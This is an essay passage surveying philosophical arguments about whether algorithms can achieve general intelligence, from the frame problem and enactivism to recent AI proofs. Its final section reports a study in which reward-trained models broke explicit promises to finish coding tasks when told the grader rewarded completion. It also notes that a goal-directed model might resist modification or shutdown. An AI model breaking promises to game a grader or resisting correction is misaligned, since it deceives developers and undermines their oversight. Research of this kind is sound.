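where $s$ is a situation and $\text{result}(\text{LookUp}, s)$ is the situation after he has looked up the number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the program might need up to 100,000 statements about what does not change. Logicians have since found ways around this. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave each kind of fact a single rule: it holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false.

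Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how an agent ignores what does not matter. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant effects so that it can ignore them, when the bomb explodes.

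Dreyfus described this broad problem before it had that name. The distinction matters for the 2022 argument because Reiter's solution assumes that someone has already chosen which facts and actions to represent, and Roli and colleagues ask where that choice comes from. Their robot with the coconuts faces the broad problem, although they cite McCarthy and Hayes for it.

### What Dreyfus left open

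Dreyfus criticized AI built from explicit facts and rules. As early as 1965 he thought that further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. He mentioned a network of resistors, which acts as a whole to find the shortest path instead of trying one route after another. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, his 1988 paper with his brother Stuart, contrasted two old visions of computers, as systems for manipulating symbols and as a means of modelling the brain. The brothers thought neural networks deserved a chance, but doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had human needs and a humanlike body.

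By 2007 several researchers had tried to build AI on Heidegger's ideas, mostly with robots that responded directly to their surroundings. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus looked for a solution in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. Freeman had recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell, and found that each familiar smell set off a pattern across the whole region. The pattern depended on what the smell meant to the rabbit, and when the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones changed too. Dreyfus concluded that a rabbit's past experience of carrots has already shaped how it perceives them, so it has no stored symbol for "carrot" whose relevance it must then work out.

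Freeman described these patterns with differential equations and simulated them on digital computers. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could model a human body and its needs in enough detail to make a machine respond as we do, but he did not claim to have proved it impossible. Simulations like Freeman's are algorithms by the 2022 paper's definition, so Roli and colleagues rule them out along with the programs they were supposed to replace.

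Roli and colleagues share Dreyfus's view that what a thing is for depends on the needs and situation of whoever is using it. They also draw on his account of ambiguity, which they treat as a source of new ideas, and add Kauffman's claim that nobody can list an object's uses in advance. Dreyfus took for granted that people have bodies and care about things, but they also wanted to explain where needs come from. Their explanation had to cover bacteria as well as people, and they found it in the biology behind enactivism.

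### Enactivism

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. At the time they called living things autopoietic machines and said that these had no purposes, because observers read purposes into them. Maturana also held that living and knowing are the same thing.

Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch gave enactivism its name in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an animal brings forth a world of things that matter to it through its own activity, rather than building an inner copy of a ready-made world. One of their examples is an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on kittens raised in the dark. During their hours in the light, some of the kittens walked about, each pulling another in a carriage. Both groups saw much the same things, but once released, the passengers bumped into objects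 and fell over edges.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch also used a computer program as an example. Bittorio, as they called it, is a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and change according to their neighbours' states. They exposed it to random 0s and 1s that could overwrite its cells. Under one rule, a single overwrite made no lasting difference, but two in a row changed the ring's pattern. They interpreted this as a minimal case of a system picking out what is significant to it from a meaningless background. They did not think Bittorio was alive, but their use of a program shows that enactivism did not begin as a case against algorithms.

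The later step that matters most for the 2022 paper came in *Life after Kant* (2002), where Andreas Weber and Varela dropped the view that purposes exist only for observers. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had argued that an organism is always at risk because it exists only through its own metabolism. A bacterium that finds no food falls apart, so its own way of existing sets the standard by which sugar is good for it. In this sense, a system that can perish has a point of view. A thermostat, by contrast, stays intact whether the room is at 15 degrees or 20, so the target of 20 matters only to the people who set it.

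In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo found a gap in this account. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a cell either produces itself or has stopped doing so. A cell that only produced itself could not detect that its condition was getting worse while it was still alive. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, an organism's ability to detect that it is approaching the limit of survival and act in time to avoid it. Only with adaptivity are some circumstances better or worse for the organism, and not just fatal or harmless.

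The account has trouble with aims that have little to do with staying alive. Bees die defending the hive, and mathematicians skip meals to work on a proof. Enactivists answer that habits and social life add further norms to the biological ones. This is plausible, but it means that survival explains only the most basic part of what matters to a person. The need to stay alive also cannot be enough for general intelligence, because a bacterium has it. At most it is a precondition, and showing that a machine without it could not be generally intelligent would take a separate argument.

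In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned enactivism into two design principles. An artificial system should generate its own identity as a system, and it should actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of its viability. They thought that giving a robot a body was not enough if nothing was at stake for it. They presented this as a research programme for engineers, not as a proof that engineers must fail.

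Roli and colleagues use much the same biology. Like Di Paolo, they hold that an organism has to regulate its exchanges with the environment as well as maintain itself, though they take this idea from Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who call it interactive autonomy. When an organism does this, they write, "the transition from matter to mattering takes place." They also conclude that no algorithm can make this transition, which depends on the further claim that organizational closure is beyond algorithms.

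Later work states that claim more cautiously. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace eight related notions of closure since 1952. These include Rosen's version (1958), Maturana and Varela's operational closure (1973), Kauffman's catalytic closure (1986) and the closure of constraints (2015), on which the 2022 paper relies. Rubin and colleagues complain that people keep confusing these notions with feedback. In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics had explained purpose as error correction in a loop, but a loop that holds a temperature steady does not make its own sensor. Rubin and colleagues also trace the Boolean network models that made Kauffman famous back to cybernetics, through the first mathematical model of nerve cells as logical switches.

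Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" to mean that no step-by-step procedure fully characterizes how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. They call this an interpretation, and accept that programs can simulate particular aspects of living things. According to the 2022 paper, some of an organism's *behaviour* is not computable. Rubin and colleagues' later claim is about how organisms come to exist and persist, so even if it is true, a machine might still be able to do everything an organism does.

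### Relevance realization

In the 2012 paper *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argued that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself, because relevant things have nothing in common except that they are relevant. They compared relevance to fitness in biology. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment, yet Darwin could explain how fit animals come about. They thought a theory could likewise describe the process that makes things relevant to someone, which they called relevance realization.

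The process they proposed works by opposition, much as one set of nerves speeds up the heart and another slows it down. A mind has to balance general-purpose methods against specialized ones, using what already works against exploring, and concentrating on one goal against spreading its effort over several. No fixed balance is right for every situation, so the tendencies continue to oppose each other and the balance shifts with results. The mind therefore never needs a definition of relevance.

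Roli and colleagues pose the same problem in terms of affordances. In their account, an agent's mortal body explains what matters to it, whereas Vervaeke explains this by competing strategies. Two years later, Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues combined the approaches in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They concede that Vervaeke's 2012 account was still "embedded in a thoroughly computationalist framework". It treated the shifting of effort among strategies as a repeated calculation and assumed that the agent had goals. The 2024 paper keeps the competing strategies but gives them a biological basis, and claims that the whole process goes beyond any algorithm.

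Part of their case is a regress argument. An algorithm that finds what is relevant by searching for the best answer needs a search space, which means a goal, a set of options and some features by which to compare them. A real situation has indefinitely many features, so something has to select the ones that define the space. If another algorithm selects them by searching, it needs a search space of its own, and so on without end. Simon had argued that limited minds cope by using rules of thumb that are good enough. Jaeger and colleagues reply that an agent must know what kind of situation it is in before it can pick the right rule of thumb, and to know that, it must already have picked out the relevant features.

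The regress stops as soon as some selection happens without a search, as it does in Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium. The bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins because ancestors that did so left more descendants. It never picked out sugar from an indefinite number of other features. An engineer can likewise fix what a program senses at the start and let experience adjust it. Jaeger and colleagues object that the engineer has then solved the problem of relevance for the program. But natural selection had solved it for the bacterium, so the regress gives no reason to treat the two differently. To distinguish the two, they need their other claim, that the bacterium's preferences serve its own survival whereas the program's serve someone else.

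The rest of their case is that an organism's goals, actions and affordances depend on one another in a circle, and none of the three comes first. Roli and colleagues had already taken this idea from the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, a co-author of the 2024 paper. Suppose a bacterium meets sugar and a toxin in the same drop of water. The opportunities the drop offers depend on the bacterium's goals, and the goals it can pursue depend on what it is able to do. When it swims away, its opportunities change, and its priorities may change too. Jaeger and colleagues add two more circles inside the organism. In one, the cell's parts produce one another. In the other, the organism's expectations guide its actions and the results correct the expectations. These expectations need not be conscious or even explicit, since an inherited habit of swimming towards sugar counts as one.

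Jaeger and colleagues say that a program can mimic these circles but never capture them completely, because their elements build one another rather than merely exchange signals. Mutual dependence alone cannot be the obstacle, since programs routinely handle it, for instance when they simulate how foxes and rabbits control each other's numbers. But a program could not completely capture a circle that keeps producing goals, actions and affordances of kinds that nobody could have listed beforehand. They claim that these circles do this, and cite the 2022 paper in support. The circle explains how new affordances could keep arising, but the case against algorithms still rests on Kauffman's premise.

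Kroner (2025) accepts the biology in the 2024 account but has not given up on building such systems. In *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, Kroner extends that account to ask which evolutionary changes turned simple organisms into ones with minds. The candidates include the abilities to reason about what might have happened instead and to detach from the present moment. Kroner expects the answer to help in developing enactive AI.

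### Levin's objection

Jaeger and colleagues describe a sharp break between living and non-living systems. They single out Michael Levin, the biologist behind the xenobots, as an opponent who sees no such break, and they classify his view as a strong form of computationalism. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) in effect rejects that label. He finds the usual computational views insufficient, as he does in his conversation with Kauffman, and he calls the distinction between organisms and machines artificial.

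Levin starts from engineered creatures that have never existed before. They were never selected for their present form, yet they have definite shapes and behaviours, and he asks where these come from. He answers that there is a space of non-physical patterns, which includes mathematical truths and, further along the same spectrum, kinds of minds. Physical things, whether evolved or built, draw on these patterns to different degrees. A mathematical fact can shape what a physical object does without being physical itself, and Levin thinks minds are related to bodies in the same way.

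Few biologists would accept this speculative metaphysics, but the objection to a sharp boundary does not depend on it. Jaeger and colleagues hold that life arose from ordinary chemistry, so matter has crossed their boundary at least once. A system built by chemists that produced and repaired itself would also meet their criteria for an agent. Roli and colleagues allow for this when they suggest robots made of living cells. They disagree with Levin about ordinary computers, which they think have no goals of their own, while Levin thinks computers may have a small share of what organisms have.

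## Where the arguments part, and how the record of AI bears on them

The case against algorithms in the 2022 paper and in the later work on relevance depends on Kauffman's premise that nobody can list the uses of an object in advance. The premise is probably true, but it is much less clear that it stops a program from finding a new use.

### From "cannot list" to "cannot compute"

Gödel's theorem implies that no algorithm can list every truth about whole numbers without also listing falsehoods. Programs still prove new theorems about whole numbers. So even a proof that no algorithm can list every use of a screwdriver would show only that every algorithm misses some uses, as people also do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman need the much stronger claim that algorithms find no new uses, or far fewer than organisms do.

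A program can also search without a list, by generating candidates and testing each one. A program that strings English words together could in principle describe any use that anyone will ever describe, though nearly all its output would be nonsense. Roli and colleagues would call this mere combination, and they would be right that recognizing the useful sentences is the hard part. But physical tests can help with that, for example by showing whether a proposed tool cracks the coconut.

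Roli and colleagues' claim that algorithms only deduce is much weaker for a robot with sensors, because what the robot does follows from its code together with data that its programmers did not have. They reply that designers still decide which variables a machine can register. A camera does deliver a fixed kind of signal, but so does an eye. They also deny that algorithms have any "freedom from immediacy", because they think inputs determine all of an algorithm's outputs. But a Turing machine's next step depends on its internal state as well as the symbol it is reading, and it may have written that symbol itself at an earlier step. Two copies of a program with different histories can therefore respond differently to the same input.

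Kauffman and Roli derive the limit on computers from a more radical claim, that set theory does not apply to uses. Under one axiom of set theory, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Kauffman and Roli conclude that this axiom fails for uses, because nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. They then try to build numbers out of uses. Zero would be the set of objects with exactly no uses, which they say we cannot get, and uses have no order, so there is no "next" use to stand for the next number. Without numbers, they also give up equations, geometry and even elementary logic.

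This argument fails at each step. The axiom defines when two sets are the same, but doesn't require that anyone be able to tell. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether both print the same numbers, yet each program prints a definite set. Sets have no inherent order. Set theorists build numbers from the empty set, so the construction doesn't depend on screwdrivers. If elementary logic failed for uses, Kauffman and Roli could not reason about uses as they do.

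Their claim is more defensible if it is about vagueness. Their list of uses for a screwdriver includes tying it to a stick to spear fish, and renting out the spear for 5% of the catch. It is unclear whether the rental is a further use of the screwdriver, so "the uses of a screwdriver" may not pick out a definite set. But a program can recognize a bald man even though "bald" is also vague.

### The coconut search in numbers

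Kauffman and Roli concede that a robot might crack the coconut on the engine block, though rarely and very slowly. How slowly depends on how it searches. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the robot has 20 possible actions at each step, that the solution takes six steps, and that each attempt lasts 10 seconds:

$$20^6 = 64{,}000{,}000 \text{ sequences} \approx 20 \text{ years}$$

Blind search is hopeless at that rate, as they say. Now suppose that the robot has learned from other tasks that hard edges break brittle things, and that this leaves three actions worth trying at each step:

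$$3^6 = 729 \text{ sequences} \approx 2 \text{ hours}$$

The robot doesn't need to have met a coconut before, or to have a score that rises with each step, which Kauffman and Roli's version lacked. But the learned guide may discard the right action. If it keeps the right one 90% of the time, it has about a 53% chance of keeping the whole solution through all six steps. On the other hand, Kauffman and Roli point out that indefinitely many sequences would open the nut. If 1,000 of the 64 million did, even blind trial and error would take only about a week on average.

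Kauffman and his co-authors could reply that the guide already contains the answer, because people chose the tasks from which the robot learned. This objection is good if the robot watched videos of people cracking nuts, but weaker if it learned by knocking objects together, since a person facing the engine block also relies on years of handling things. The dispute is then about how good a guide a program can learn, and only experiments can settle that.

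### Acting without a complete model

In *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, Jaeger calls his case an incompleteness argument about modelling. He argues that an organism can always do something that a model of it left out, so every model of it is partial. That may well be right, but it limits people who describe organisms. It would limit a machine in the same way only if the machine needed a complete model to act.

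Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that a machine as intelligent as a person would need models that nobody can build. Their argument concerns complex systems, which keep changing their parts and the range of states they can be in, much as Kauffman says of the living world. Small differences at the start can also lead to large ones later. The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, restates one of their arguments in his own words, roughly as follows:

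1. No computer can model certain complex systems accurately enough.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling some of those systems accurately enough.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Simon grants step 1 for the sake of argument and finds an ambiguity in "cope". If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of all these systems, then people don't cope, since nobody can predict the weather a month ahead. If it means anything less, a computer might manage it without accurate models, and step 3 is false. Approximations are often good enough. There is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies under gravity, but NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home.

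Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody could emulate a brain on a computer. Here Simon distinguishes reproducing a particular brain's activity exactly from reproducing the way brains of that type work. The first may be impossible, but brains could still be computers. The second doesn't require predicting what any one brain will do, just as a climate simulation can produce realistic weather without forecasting next month's.

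In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2023) adds that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that existing mathematics falls short. They offer no impossibility proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Rapaport also thinks partial models are an advantage, because an agent that attended to everything could never act. Dreyfus and the enactivists would agree that attending to everything is a danger, but they disagree with Rapaport over whether a program can learn what to leave out.

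### Behaviour or understanding

Penrose's four viewpoints help separate claims about what machines can do from claims about what they are. On viewpoint A, a program is enough for a mind. On B, a program can only imitate a mind, and on C it cannot fully imitate one. On D, science cannot explain minds. Most of the authors in the table write about intelligence or agency, so their places are approximate.

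| Author | Nearest viewpoint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | C or D | Thinks no machine can match everything a mind does, but proposes no physics |
| Penrose | C | Expects a non-computable process in the brain |
| Searle | B | Accepts perfect imitation without understanding |
| Seth | B | Ties consciousness, though not intelligence, to life |
| Dreyfus | C in practice | Doubted that programs would match human skill, but claimed no proof |
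| Enactivists | B or C | Differ over whether life limits what a system does or only what it is |
| Vervaeke in 2012 | Compatible with A | Described relevance realization in computational terms |
| Jaeger and colleagues in 2024 | C | Hold that no program fully captures relevance realization, but need no new physics |
| Kauffman and Roli | C | Think the mind is partly quantum |
| Roli and colleagues | C, at times B | Deny that algorithms can improvise, but allow that they might imitate an agent |
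| Landgrebe and Smith | C | Think nobody can model a brain well enough to emulate it |
| Levin | None | Thinks bodies and machines both draw on non-physical patterns |

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to machine consciousness by whether they concern what a system does, the procedure it follows or its physical make-up. They find enactivist objections at all three levels, which makes enactivism hard to place. They also separate objections that make digital consciousness unlikely from those that rule it out.

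The 2022 paper also shifts between what systems do and how they do it. Its central conclusion, that some of an organism's behaviour is not computable, is about what systems do. But when Roli and colleagues discuss surprising programs, they write that AI can "easily fool us by mimicking creative behavior", which places the difference in how the behaviour comes about. They give two replies to the objection that nobody could tell such a mimic from a true agent. They point to self-maintenance, and they say that their account explains more than an algorithmic one, under which they could not even ask their questions. The second reply is a reason to study organisms their way, but it does not provide a test that a mimic would fail.

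They could make a more testable claim by saying that mimicry breaks down in unfamiliar situations. Around 1900 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been responding to tiny movements people made unknowingly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a case like this in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. If algorithms mimic intelligence in the same way Hans did, careful tests should reveal it.

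### What machines have done

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman used mathematics as an example of work that depends on insight, which they said "is not algorithmic". By late 2026, AI systems were solving some of the best-known problems in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.

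In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a solution that lets someone check it by reading only a few symbols. The AI's code differed from the two she named from earlier work, the long code and the short code. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. The proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, but a day after its release hardly anyone understood it.

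Another result resembles the switch between frames of reference that, according to the 2022 paper, algorithms cannot make. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model brought in ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and people substantially improved on its result within weeks. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof by Anthropic models of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean version of the proof at 17.4 million lines.

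Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would probably answer that people posed these problems, wrote the mathematics from which the models learned and decided what counts as a proof. They never denied that machines can deduce, and Jaeger has since listed long proofs among the things algorithms do better than people. But their point in the 2022 paper was about how mathematicians *find* proofs. If mathematicians do this through insight, then either algorithms can have insights too or they can find proofs some other way.

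The paper's central claim is that an algorithm cannot discover properties that were not "at least implicitly" in its original ontology, and "implicitly" can be read in two ways. If it covers anything that follows from a program's code and data, the claim is true of every possible program, but only because a program's output always follows from its code and data, and no achievement could count against it. If it means that the designers had in some sense already supplied the idea, the claim is a substantive one about machines. The Unique Games proof is then evidence against it, since an expert who had spent years on the problem did not recognize the construction.

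These results do not affect Lucas's and Penrose's logical argument, which depends on a truth that the system cannot prove, whereas any proof that Lean accepts follows from Lean's axioms. They do weaken the broader idea that only conscious understanding can lead to deep new proofs. Searle's argument is also unaffected, because he allowed that the room's answers could be perfect. The evidence on Dreyfus is mixed. The systems that succeeded are neural networks, which fits his criticism of hand-written rules, but they have neither human needs nor a human body, and he doubted that a network could generalize as people do without them.

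Enactivists and the relevance theorists have a better defence. They can argue that mathematics is what Jaeger calls a small world, in which the problem is already well defined, and that defining the problem is the harder task. But a mathematician looking for a proof must still pick a few promising ideas out of an enormous number, which is a problem of relevance even if the goal is fixed. The AI proofs show that a program can solve that part of the relevance problem without being alive.

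None of this settles whether a robot can improvise with physical objects as a crow does. Asking a language model about engine blocks and coconuts would prove little, because the 2022 paper may well be in its training data. A fairer test would use objects made for the experiment, with uses that appear nowhere in the training data. The robot would have a goal but no hint about which properties mattered, and people would attempt the same task for comparison. If robots kept failing where people succeeded, that would support Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's claim about behaviour. Success would count against the claim, unless the three again attributed it to an ontology that was there implicitly.

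Kauffman and Roli did make one prediction about computers without bodies, that they will never pass the Turing test if passing requires finding new affordances outside a program's ontology. In this test, a machine tries to convince a questioner by written conversation that it is human. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) describes disagreement about whether language models have passed and whether passing would show intelligence. Even an undisputed pass would not refute Kauffman and Roli, because they could conclude that the test does not require finding new affordances.

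### Goals and danger

Because Roli and colleagues think algorithms want nothing, they do not expect machines to try to replace us. They still call for urgent regulation and worry about the algorithms already in use. "It is not Skynet, but Facebook, that will probably kill us in the end," they write, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. They are also wary of machines made from living cells. They argue that an AGI that really chose its own goals would by definition not share our interests, and that people might be unable to control it.

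A system can cause harm in pursuit of an aim without wanting anything in the biological sense. It only has to reliably pick actions that lead to a result that is bad for people. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training produces such aims. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. None of the versions had received safety training.

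The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

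The researchers had planted the information about the grader, but not the models' growing tendency to side with it against the developers. Roli and colleagues could correctly say that the aim is still borrowed, because people designed the system of rewards. The 2022 definition of AGI would also require the models to have chosen the aim for reasons of their own, which they did not. But the aim worries safety researchers because it can conflict with what developers intend, whether or not it is borrowed.

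Enactivists can still hold that nothing is good or bad *for* a program, since it has no life to lose. This matters for whether a program could suffer or have interests, but the danger to people depends on what the program does. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions, neither of which requires biological needs. They note that a model might seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In Roli and colleagues' account, an organism has goals because it must preserve itself. A machine that already has a goal could come to protect itself, since being changed or switched off would make it less likely to reach that goal. The o3 experiment did not test for this, and it gives no evidence that the models would try to replace people.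 It does show that a model need not be alive to acquire an aim its developers did not intend.
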